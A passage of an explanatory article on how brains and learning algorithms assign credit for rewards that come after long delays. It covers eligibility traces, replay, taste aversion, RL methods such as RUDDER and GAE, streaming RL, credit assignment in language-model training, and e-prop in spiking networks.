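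A cascade also works only if its peak matches the delay. If the reward comes after half the expected delay, the ten-stage trace of the cause has reached only 18% of its peak. If the reward comes after twice the expected delay, the trace has fallen to 6% of its peak. This is a small problem when anatomy fixes the delay, as with the 120 milliseconds that visual errors take to reach the flocculus. But a rat pressing a lever for the first time cannot know whether the food will take five seconds or thirty.

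For much longer delays, the network has to store fewer events. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues simulated chemical error signals that travel backward along nerve fibres and take two minutes to cross each layer of the network, during which the network receives 600 images. They let only the 1.25% of images with the largest errors leave traces, or seven or eight every two minutes. The networks could then learn, and more stages again helped, but learning got worse in the earlier layers, where the delays added up. Soltoggio and Steil's threshold for forming tags relies on the same principle, that a long memory is most useful when few events enter it.

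### Cues that become rewards

With secondary reinforcement or temporal-difference (TD) learning, an action's trace has to last only until a cue that predicts the reward appears. According to Edmund Fantino's 1969 delay reduction hypothesis, the more a cue shortens the expected wait for the reward, the more rewarding the cue becomes. Suppose a pigeon can peck either of two keys, and food comes an average of 60 seconds after the choice begins. One key eventually produces a light 10 seconds before food, and the other a light 40 seconds before food. The first light shortens the expected wait by 50 seconds and the second by 20, so the hypothesis predicts that the pigeon will make 50/(50 + 20), or 71%, of its pecks on the first key. Various experiments fit the hypothesis.

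When the delay is long, the timing of a cue involves a trade-off. A cue just after the action comes while the trace is still strong, but it is a weak reward because it shortens the wait only a little. A cue just before the food is a strong reward, but it may come after the trace has gone. A chain of cues could avoid this trade-off, but experiments have shown only very short chains.

### Keeping the action active

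If no cue fills the gap, the brain could keep the neurons that drove the action firing until the reward arrives. Sosis and Rubin needed this mechanism in their model of the striatum. When they silenced the input after each choice and the delay was long compared with the trace's time constant, the trace had almost vanished by the time dopamine arrived, so the synapses hardly changed. They therefore assumed that the cortex keeps firing at a reduced rate in the channel for the chosen action and stays silent in the other. Late dopamine can then still change the synapses that drove the choice.

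This was an assumption of the model, though the recordings by Her and colleagues make it plausible. Their rats had only one choice to remember. An animal that does not yet know which of its actions matters would have a harder problem, because it could not keep the neurons for a dozen actions firing separately until the food arrived.

### Replaying the past

The brain can also recreate the activity after it has ended. When a rat pauses or sleeps after running through a maze, place cells in its hippocampus often fire again in the order of a recent path, or in reverse. *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection* (Ehsani and Cheng, 2026) cites evidence that reverse replay helps the animal evaluate the route it has just taken and carries information about reward back along that route.

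The bursts of activity that contain replay typically last from tens to a few hundred milliseconds. Suppose a rat runs for ten seconds before it finds food, and the traces at its synapses decay with a time constant of one second. By the end of the run, 0.005% of the trace from the first step remains. If the hippocampus then replays the whole run in 0.2 seconds, it creates a new trace for the first step, and 82% of that trace remains at the end of the replay, when dopamine could act on it.

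Ehsani and Cheng studied what replay could add to learning with eligibility traces. In their spiking network, place cells connect to neurons that determine which way a simulated animal moves. While the animal explores an open arena, a reward signal strengthens the synapses that were active on its way to the goal. During rest, the network receives only random noise, which triggers bursts of activity that follow the stored paths.

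The effect of replay depended on the task. Replay during a run towards a goal helped the simulated animal find shortcuts, and replay of the same paths during rest consolidated good sequences of actions. After random foraging, the replayed sequences resembled random walks, which helped spread learning to neighbouring places.

The plasticity rule in this model strengthens synapses regardless of which neuron fires first, so the model also rescales each neuron's outgoing connections during rest to keep their total strength constant. The neuromodulator stays at a steady level during rest, with no separate signal for reward. Replay therefore consolidates and spreads links that a reward has already strengthened. The model does not test whether replay can connect a new reward to a path whose traces have faded.

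### Why taste aversion works after hours

Animals can learn to avoid a food that makes them ill hours later, often after a single experience. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and half an hour later injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Two days later, mice that had first tasted the drink on the day of the injection strongly avoided it, while mice that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

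This problem is easier because the illness has few candidate causes. At the pace of the rat that performed twelve other acts in five seconds, an animal would perform more than 4,000 acts in half an hour, but it might taste only one new food. Its brain is also predisposed to connect illness with flavours.

Zimmerman and colleagues traced the link to the central amygdala, part of a region long known for its role in learning about danger. They followed the same neurons while mice drank, felt ill and tasted the flavour again days later. During drinking, 34% of the neurons responded to the new flavour and 11% to water. Almost all of them became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so continuous firing does not seem to bridge the half-hour delay.

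Certain neurons in the hindbrain signal illness and connect directly to the central amygdala. When Zimmerman and colleagues stimulated these neurons half an hour after the drink, the amygdala neurons that had responded to the new flavour fired again, while those that had responded to water were hardly affected. Lithium chloride had the same effect, unless the researchers destroyed the illness neurons first. Stimulating the illness neurons without injecting lithium chloride also made mice avoid a new flavour, but not a familiar one.

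The illness signal reactivated some flavour neurons more strongly than others, and the most strongly reactivated ones responded more to the flavour days later. This suggests that the illness signal brings back the activity it has to change, so the two do not have to overlap in time by chance. But in ordinary replay, the hippocampus can repeat a path without such a signal.

Something must still mark which neurons to reactivate. New flavours raised the activity of protein kinase A (PKA) in the central amygdala, but familiar ones hardly did. (PKA is also part of the proposed chemistry of the striatal trace.) Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that PKA starts a chemical eligibility trace that makes these neurons more responsive to the illness signal. But the measured rise lasted only tens of seconds, and the longer-lasting effects needed to cover the rest of the half hour are still hypothetical.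 The experiments also did not determine how well the illness signal distinguishes between several new flavours from the same meal.

### How programs send credit across long delays

Researchers in reinforcement learning have built artificial counterparts to some of these mechanisms. A common test is the key-to-door task, in which an agent (a program controlling a simulated body) can pick up a key in one room. It then spends a long time collecting apples for points in another room before reaching a door, which it can open for a reward only if it has the key.

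Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, explain why this is hard for standard methods. Their apple-collecting phases typically last 30 seconds, or 450 steps. With a discount factor of 0.96, a reward 450 steps away keeps about one hundred-millionth of its value. Without discounting, the reward keeps its full value, but the agent's return also includes all the points from the apples, which vary by chance. Hung and colleagues measure the quality of the learning signal as

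signal-to-noise ratio ≈ (average update)² / (C × variance of apple points + other variance)

where C does not depend on the rewards. If the apple points vary a lot, doubling their variance roughly halves the ratio. A longer trace does not help, because it connects the key to the apples as well as to the door.

The table lists five methods from 2018 to 2021 that address parts of this problem.

| Method | What gets the credit | What it needs that a trace does not |
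|---|---|---|
| Temporal value transport | Moments that the agent recalls when predicting a later reward | A searchable memory of the episode |
| RUDDER | Steps that change the predicted total reward | Completed episodes and a network trained to predict their total reward |
| Hindsight credit assignment | Actions that are more common before an outcome than usual | A learned estimate of which action came before each outcome |
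| Expected eligibility traces | States that usually come before the current one | A learned average trace for each state |
| Synthetic returns | States that help to predict a later reward | A stored list of the episode's states and a learned measure of their effect |

### Recalling the cause

In temporal value transport, a method from Hung and colleagues, the agent stores a compressed record of every moment. To predict the reward at the door, it learns to search this memory for whether it picked up the key. Whenever the agent retrieves a memory strongly enough, the algorithm adds a fraction of the value predicted at the door to the reward at the remembered moment. Ordinary learning can then reinforce picking up the key as if it had earned an immediate reward.

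For the process to start, the agent has to pick up the key by chance in a few early episodes. In the main version of the task, only the agent with temporal value transport learned to pick it up reliably. That agent also solved a longer task in which it had to fetch a key, collect apples, open a door to see a coloured square, collect more apples and choose the matching square. The other agents picked the right square at chance level.

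Sending value to remembered moments can also do harm, because an agent may recall an action that had no effect on the reward and learn to repeat it. On a set of ordinary tasks without long delays, adding temporal value transport usually made little difference to the agent's performance, but slightly lowered it on one task. Hung and colleagues call the algorithm heuristic and note that it learns slowly, whereas people can sometimes quickly discover a connection between events far apart in time.

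Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, replaced the search through memory with a sum over all past states. They trained a network to predict each reward as

reward now ≈ b(current state) + g(current state) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + …]

Here b is the part of the reward that the current state explains, c is the contribution of each earlier state, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether earlier states matter now. An apple's points depend on the current state, so b can account for them. The reward at the door also depends on the key, so c becomes large for the state in which the agent picked it up. From then on, the algorithm adds c to the reward as soon as the agent enters that state.

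Raposo and colleagues tested this on a game of catching 20 falling balls, with all the points held back until the end. Their agent learned to catch every ball within 60 million steps, while the same agent without synthetic returns averaged 13 after 200 million. The method also reached human-level scores in the Atari game Skiing, which has a long delay before its main reward, with 25 times fewer steps than the best earlier agent. (That comparison uses each agent's best run.)

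The formula assumes that an earlier state affects the reward at only one later point. This assumption fails in a task where, for example, one key opens several doors at different times. Raposo and colleagues left such tasks to future work.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network on completed episodes to predict, at every step, the episode's total reward. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the reward for that step. Suppose that, apart from the apples, the network predicts a final reward of 0.2 at the start, 0.8 once the agent has the key and 1 once it opens the door. Picking up the key then earns 0.6 and opening the door earns 0.2. Together with the 0.2 at the start, these add up to the original reward of 1.

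RUDDER uses this difference as the reward itself, whereas TD learning would use it to correct its predictions. RUDDER's network processes the whole episode during training, so information about the outcome does not have to move back one state at a time.

The network needs its own memory, which tends to keep its prediction steady until something important happens. Without it, the network would have to make a fresh prediction from each situation, and the random errors in those predictions would look like small rewards and punishments.

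Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that this redistribution never changes which policy is best, because it preserves each episode's total reward. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward after every step is zero, so the agent only has to average the immediate reward for each action. They also proved that the number of updates one-step TD needs can grow exponentially with the delay. This happens, for example, if the learner weights all its past experience equally, so each new update counts for less. With a fixed learning rate, as in the ten-state chain, the number grows only in proportion to the delay.

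On three artificial tasks, RUDDER learned faster at every delay than the methods with eligibility traces. Across 52 Atari games, it learned faster than a standard method on 32 and more slowly on 20, and it had the higher final score on 29. The largest gains came in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Training the extra network wastes time when rewards are not delayed, and the network has trouble with very long episodes.

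Later researchers looked for simpler ways to divide up the reward. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several of them. One gives every step an equal share of the final reward, like a trace that never fades, so it relies entirely on repetition to find the cause. Another learns a reward for each step so that these rewards add up to the total. A third does this with a random selection of steps, which needs less computing but gives less accurate estimates.

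### Learning which actions and states are relevant

TD(λ) uses time as its only measure of relevance, as Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, point out. Their method instead learns how likely it is that the agent took a certain action, given what happened later. The credit for an action is

(h/π − 1) × reward

where π is the action's usual probability and h is its probability given the later state. Suppose the agent picks up the key in half of all episodes, and the door never opens without it. Looking back from an open door, the probability that the agent picked up the key is 1, so h/π is 2 and picking it up gets credit equal to the full reward. If the agent also turned left at the first apple in half of all episodes, whether or not the door opened, h/π is 1 and turning left gets no credit.

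Without discounting, the length of the delay does not appear in this formula. The method can also learn about actions the agent did not take. For example, leaving the key behind has an h of 0, so it gets negative credit. ANCCR makes a similar comparison when working backward from a reward, but it subtracts a cue's usual trace instead of dividing by a usual probability.

The difficulty is learning h. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method only on small tasks they had designed to show particular problems. When only the first choice mattered and random rewards followed it, the version based on later states was the least affected by the noise. A second version, based on the total reward, did no better there than a standard method, because it also had to learn the pattern of the noise. But when the agent could not observe the later states properly, only the second version helped.

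*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presented hindsight credit assignment as an alternative to methods that rely only on foresight. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addressed the practical problem of estimating the ratio h/π well enough to train larger agents. This is especially hard with an untrained agent, because its actions contain little information about how the episode will end.

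van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, changed the trace itself. With an ordinary trace, the reward at the door does not raise the value of a spare key that the agent could have used instead. An expected trace is the average of all the traces that the agent has had on reaching the current state:

z(s) = average of e, given that the agent is in state s

The algorithm learns this average, the expected trace, and multiplies it by the TD error in place of the trace e. In one example, an agent wandered at random across a grid, and the far corner gave a reward in one episode out of five on average. The first reward came in the seventh episode. TD(λ) then changed only the values along that episode's path, whereas the expected trace also changed values along the paths from earlier, unrewarded episodes.

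van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if the current state contains everything relevant about the past, expected traces give the same average update as ordinary traces, with equal or lower variance. If the state leaves something out, the average trace mixes together histories that ought to remain separate. When values and traces are both weighted sums of features, the algorithm generally ends up with the same values as one-step TD, so it loses the protection against permanent bias that long traces provide. A mixing parameter, η (eta), allows a compromise between the two kinds of trace. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) later treated these as counterfactual and factual credit assignment, the two ends of a single range.

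An expected trace could also explain part of what Krausz and colleagues saw in rats, whose dopamine rose on a route they had not taken on their last visit. If a rat had used that route before, the average trace at the reward would include it, and the rat would not need a map to update the route's value. But expected traces fade as fast as ordinary ones, so they spread credit to more paths without reaching further into the past.

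## Do traces and broadcast signals help artificial systems today?

Eligibility traces and broadcast signals help artificial systems, but mostly in altered forms. The standard algorithms of deep reinforcement learning get the effect of a trace from stored data rather than a running record. Many developers of language models give every part of an answer the same credit. The spiking networks that learn best use traces much like those in the brain models, but send each neuron its own error signal.

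### A trace computed from stored steps

Deep reinforcement learning uses multilayer neural networks to choose actions and estimate values. One of its most widely used algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that predicts value. For each action, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. It then makes actions with positive advantages more likely.

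PPO estimates the advantage with a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

A = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

Here δ₁ is the TD error just after the action, δ₂ is the next one, and so on. The same sum gave the difference between the λ-return and a state's value, so GAE is the forward view of TD(λ). The actor also has a backward view, which Elelimy and White (2026) describe in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each of the actor's weights has a trace of how much it raised the probability of recent actions, and each new TD error changes the weights in proportion to their traces.

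Suppose TD errors of 0, 0.2 and −0.5 follow an action, and the episode then ends. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, the action's advantage is 0 + 0.19 − 0.45 = −0.26.

GAE, like the λ-return, gives all the leftover weight to the full return when an episode ends. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) calls this effect tail-mass collapse. With λ at 0.95, the full return gets 0.6% of the weight for an action 100 steps from the end, but 63% for an action ten steps from it. GAE therefore does much less averaging for late actions than for early ones.

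### Why stored data displaced running traces

PPO often collects about 2,000 steps before it updates its networks. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games in 2015, keeps up to a million steps in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), researchers adopted such methods to reuse experience that is hard to collect, and because neural networks were unstable when they learned from each step as it came. DQN's developers found that it could "diverge catastrophically" without stored data.

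A running trace has to follow the steps in order, so it does not fit training on random samples from a replay buffer. Algorithms with replay buffers therefore tend to use one-step TD errors, or returns that count only three to five actual rewards, so credit moves back slowly to earlier actions.

In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested how much modern algorithms depend on stored experience. They cut the buffers of DQN, PPO and SAC to a single step. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, median scores across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks were close to random play. Two classical methods designed to learn without stored experience, Q-learning and an actor-critic, also failed when they used deep networks. Most small and moderate buffers gave poor results too.

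### Learning from a stream

Elsayed and colleagues' remedy, Stream-X, combines eligibility traces with several ways of keeping learning stable. It rescales the inputs and rewards, normalises the activity in each layer, and starts with few connections. It also limits how far each weight can move in one step. If u is the TD error multiplied by the weight's trace, then

v ← max(βv, |u|)

change in weight = α × u/v

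where β is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast v forgets past peaks. (A tiny added constant prevents division by zero.) Since v is at least as large as u, no step can change a weight by more than α. Such a limit is especially useful with accumulating traces, which can grow large and make a value overshoot.

With one fixed setting per algorithm, Stream-X often matched algorithms with full buffers. The traces mattered more in some tasks than in others. Removing them severely lowered the score in the Atari game Frostbite, but in Enduro only the limit on weight changes made much difference. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) notes that the version for choosing between separate actions resets its traces after each exploratory action, as Watkins's Q(λ) does, so heavy exploration limits how far back the traces can reach.

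The memory saving is large. A million images of 32 by 32 pixels take up about a gigabyte, roughly 2,000 times the working memory of the microcontroller on which Elsayed and colleagues trained a program to play Pong. The program learned from the screen image, and its win rate rose from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps.

Learning from a stream may also help when conditions change. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a floor that switched between high and low friction every two million steps. The streaming learner recovered after every switch and performed better on later visits to each surface. SAC's performance collapsed after the first switch, when most of the data in its buffer came from the old floor. It still failed once new data had replaced the old, so the old data does not explain the continued failure.

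### Getting the step sizes right

Modern neural networks usually learn with an optimiser such as Adam, which keeps adjusting a separate step size for each weight. This causes a problem for traces, because a weight's step size can change before the reward arrives. Suppose it is 0.1 when the weight contributes to a prediction and 0.01 when the reward arrives ten steps later. The forward view calculates the update for the moment of the prediction, so it would use 0.1. A program that multiplies the faded trace by the current step size would use 0.01 instead.

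Elelimy and White proved that, to match the forward view, the step size has to enter the trace when the prediction is made:

e ← γλe + α × (effect of the weight on the current prediction)

Adam cannot meet this condition exactly. Its step size depends on the size of the forward-view update, which includes TD errors that have not occurred yet. Elelimy and White's alternative uses only how strongly each weight has been affecting the network's output. (As in the original result for TD(λ), the proof assumes that the weights stay fixed during an episode.)

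On most of seven simulated control tasks, their actor-critic did about as well as PPO or better, although PPO was better at a two-legged walking task. Their versions of Q-learning beat Stream-X on all five simplified Atari games tested. Compared with DQN and its replay buffer, they did better on one game, about equally well on two and worse on two. All of these tests used fairly small networks.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) addressed another source of instability. Ordinary TD updates do not account for the effect of a weight change on the next state's value, and they can diverge when the learner uses a neural network or another policy's data. Gradient TD methods correct for this, and the 2025 work combined them with traces. The correction improved results at the time but brought no clear benefit in Elelimy and White's control tasks, perhaps because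 their step sizes had already made learning more stable. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead specifies how much an update should change the prediction and solves for a step size that approximately achieves this. Its results were often comparable to those of methods that use stored data.

A trace in an ordinary network records which weights contributed to recent predictions, but it does not help the agent remember what it saw. The agent needs a recurrent network for that, where activity feeds back into the network at the next step. The learner must also work out which weights led the network to remember something useful. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) does this by keeping a running calculation of each weight's effect on the current memory. This normally takes a great deal of computation,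 but if each unit feeds back only to itself, the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. The method was competitive with PPO on five memory tasks.

Learning is harder on physical robots. A legged robot trained by Elsayed and colleagues took about ten hours to learn to face a given direction accurately. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, learning to walk on four legs or handle objects from scratch is still inefficient without stored data.

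### One reward after thousands of tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When developers train one to solve mathematics problems, each token is an action. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A long solution can contain thousands of tokens, and the only reward comes after the last one.

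Developers usually set γ to 1 here, so in GAE the final reward's direct weight fades by a factor of λ per token.

| λ | 10 tokens before the end | 100 tokens before | 1,000 tokens before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The usual default of 0.95 comes from games and simulated robots, where rewards arrive throughout an episode.

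Fading would do little harm if the critic were accurate. Suppose a mistaken step lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 20%, and the critic's estimates reflect this. The TD error at that step is −0.6, so the mistake is penalised immediately, however far it is from the end. But the critic is trained on the same late reward, and with λ at 0.95 its training signal fades before it reaches the early tokens.

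In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) identified a second fault besides this fading. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. This model gives low scores to unfinished answers, so the critic's estimates rise as the answer gets longer and the TD errors tend to be positive. Early tokens have more of these errors after them, so they get too much credit. The language model then learns to write shorter answers, and its reasoning gets worse.

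Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on answers from a fixed language model and kept the critic's λ at 1 throughout. They then varied the actor's λ. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training method | Critic's λ | Actor's λ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
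| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

The actor did worst with λ at 1, probably because its updates varied too much from one answer to the next. It did well at 0.95, even though at that setting the final reward has almost no direct weight for tokens more than a few hundred places from the end. The critic's predictions must have supplied most of the credit for early tokens, much as a cue that predicts food can shorten the time an animal's trace has to last.

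### The same credit for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, removes the critic. The language model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, all the tokens in an answer share its advantage, whereas PPO estimates one for each token.

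This amounts to a broadcast signal with a trace that never fades. It does without a critic, which saves the memory a second large network would need and avoids the errors of a badly trained one. But if an answer contains a mistaken step that the model later corrects, the mistake gets the same credit as the correction, and training can separate the two only over many answers. Under the shorter answer limit used in the table above, GRPO solved 35.8% of the AIME problems, fewer than the best PPO versions.

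Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) added traces to GRPO in *GRPO-λ*. They rewrote the GAE update in its backward form, where each token's TD error multiplies a fading sum over that token and earlier ones. GRPO has no critic to provide a true TD error, so they used the answer's group advantage at every token.

That substitution changes what the trace does. If every token receives the same signal, a token n places from the end (counting the last token as 1) has a total weight of

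1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

apart from a limit on how far each update can go. With λ at 0.99, the last token has a weight of 1, the token 100 places from the end has 63, and the first tokens of a long answer have almost 100. GRPO-λ therefore weights tokens by their position, and cannot pick out one mistaken step from the steps around it.

It still raised accuracy in four models by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and several sets of training problems. In the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 45.1%. A variant that gives extra weight to the earliest tokens also beat GRPO in tests on smaller models, and sometimes beat the standard trace. However, Parthasarathi and colleagues tested only mathematics. Training was also less stable than with GRPO, and they had to limit negative advantages to −0.1.

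### Estimating what each token contributed

Finding the mistaken step requires estimating how likely the answer is to succeed from each point. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, describes a direct method called VinePPO, which stops partway through an answer, has the model finish it several times from there, and averages the rewards. If eight of ten continuations are correct, the estimated value at that point is 0.8. VinePPO did better than ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems. But estimating a value at every token of a 1,000-token answer, with ten continuations each, would take 10,000 continuations.

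A better critic could avoid this drawback. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and Frans, 2026) describes a critic that receives privileged information in its input text. This critic assigned credit to individual tokens more accurately, and the language model improved faster. The researchers could also train the critic on stored data first, then adapt the language model with few new answers.

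### How e-prop splits the gradient

Backpropagation through time is an exact method for assigning credit in spiking networks. It records the network's activity, then works backward from the errors to find how much each weight contributed at each step. Brains cannot work backward through their activity this way, and a small chip may not have enough memory to store the recording. E-prop, which Guillaume Bellec and colleagues published in 2020, replaces the backward pass with eligibility traces that the network updates as it runs.

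In *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025) give the derivation. Let w be the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and let zⱼ(t) be 1 if neuron j spikes at step t and 0 if it does not. The weight can affect the network's total error, or loss, only through neuron j's spikes, so

d(loss)/dw = sum over t of d(loss)/dzⱼ(t) × dzⱼ(t)/dw

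The second factor is the eligibility trace. For a simple neuron it is

e(t) = ψⱼ(t) × pᵢ(t)

where pᵢ is a fading record of the input neuron's spikes. The term ψⱼ is largest when neuron j's voltage is near its firing threshold, because a slightly stronger input could then have changed whether it fired. (A spike is all or nothing and has no useful slope, so ψⱼ is a smooth substitute.)

The first factor is harder to calculate, because a spike affects the output both directly and through other neurons. E-prop keeps only the direct effect. Suppose an extra spike in neuron j raises the output by 0.2 directly, then by another 0.5 a few steps later because it excited another neuron. The exact method would use 0.7, but e-prop uses 0.2.

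A spike's direct effect also lasts for a while, because the output neurons respond gradually. E-prop handles this by reordering the sum, as the backward view of TD(λ) does, so that each error acts on all the earlier traces as soon as it occurs. The resulting rule is

change in w = −α × sum over t of Lⱼ(t) × ē(t)

Here ē is the trace, smoothed to match the output neurons' response. The learning signal Lⱼ is the sum of the output errors, each multiplied by a feedback weight to neuron j. These weights can be fixed random numbers.

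An eligibility trace can outlast a change in the neuron's voltage if another part of the neuron's state changes more slowly. In one task, a simulated mouse passes cues on its left and right and, after a delay, must turn towards the side that had more. Networks trained with e-prop solved this task using neurons whose firing thresholds rise after each spike and recover slowly. The slow recovery preserved both the network's memory of the cues and the traces needed to learn from them.

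### E-prop in large networks

The original program updated every synapse at every time step. This wastes computation, because a typical cortical neuron may fire only about three times a second, leaving some 3,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds between spikes. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues update a synapse only when a spike arrives there, using stored histories to calculate what happened since the last spike. Their version learned as well as the original on two of the original's tasks, including the one with the simulated mouse. It also learned to recognise handwritten digits from the output of a camera that registers changes in brightness.

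They then made the model more like a brain by adding signal delays and removing the central clock that triggered updates. This hardly affected accuracy on the digits. The program also ran efficiently with up to two million neurons, each with 10,000 incoming synapses from other neurons in the network. But in those speed tests the neurons fired at random regardless of their inputs, so the tests do not show that a network of this size can learn a task.

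### Balancing a humanoid robot

*Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (Atwi, Roux and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training the same spiking network of 512 neurons. The network controlled the leg joints of a simulated full-size robot and learned by copying a conventional controller that could already make the robot walk. Survival is the average share of a ten-second trial that the robot completed before falling.

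| Training of the connections between neurons | Signal | Survival | Average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the output connections learn) | None | 43.7% | 10.8 per second |
| Reward-modulated STDP | One signal for all neurons | 11.2% | 158 per second |
| E-prop | A separate signal for each neuron | 100% | 10.0 per second |
| Backpropagation through time | Exact gradient | 98.0% | 10.9 per second |

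The difference between e-prop and backpropagation through time was within the variation between runs. E-prop's weight changes pointed in almost the same direction as the exact gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The indirect effects that e-prop leaves out therefore mattered little in this task.

Reward-modulated STDP did worse than leaving the connections untrained. Atwi and colleagues blame the shared signal, which is the same for a neuron that helped and one that did nothing. That fits the earlier calculation that 511 other neurons sharing the signal would produce noise about 23 times as large as the useful change. The firing rate probably made the result worse, because Izhikevich's rule depends on chance pairings being rare, and at 158 spikes a second they are common.

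The comparison mainly tests structural credit assignment, because the network received an error at every control step. It does not show whether e-prop would work as well with a single late reward. E-prop also controlled the robot's speed less accurately than the original controller, with an average error of 0.71 metres per second compared with 0.09.

On the real robot, the e-prop network fell in every trial after walking for three to nine seconds. A network trained with backpropagation through time also fell after a few seconds, so the local rule probably did not cause the falls. Neither network had trained with the variations in friction and weight that had prepared the original controller for the real world.

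### What local rules save

Backpropagation through time has to store the state of every neuron at every step. In the humanoid task, one episode has 5,000 steps, so storing four numbers per neuron at each step takes about 10 million numbers. E-prop stores about three traces for each of roughly 39,000 trainable input and internal connections, or about 120,000 numbers, regardless of the episode's length.

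The memory advantage of traces shrinks when neurons have many synapses. With 10,000 incoming synapses per neuron, storing three traces per synapse takes 30,000 numbers per neuron. By the same count, backpropagation through time would need less memory for any episode shorter than 7,500 steps. The event-driven version can reduce the memory needed because it calculates a synapse's update from stored histories only when a spike arrives.

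Simpler rules can do well on easy tasks. Tang and Xie (2026), in *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation*, reached 97.1% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits with a three-factor rule and randomly weighted feedback. They cite 88% to 90% for earlier networks with reward-modulated STDP. Every layer had direct connections to the output that learned by a separate rule, so it is unclear how much the three-factor rule contributed. In a smaller network, accuracy stayed at about 90% with 5% of the possible connections to the output. Such sparse connections would suit neuromorphic chips, which are built to run spiking networks and do most of their work only when a spike occurs, but Tang and Xie did not measure the energy saved.

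*Spiking Decision Transformers* (Pandey and Biswas, 2025) describes a spiking controller that matched a conventional network on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with fewer than ten spikes per decision. Pandey and Biswas estimate that it could use less than one ten-thousandth of the energy of a conventional controller, but this figure was not measured on a chip. The controller uses a three-factor rule only in its final layer, and backpropagation trains the rest.
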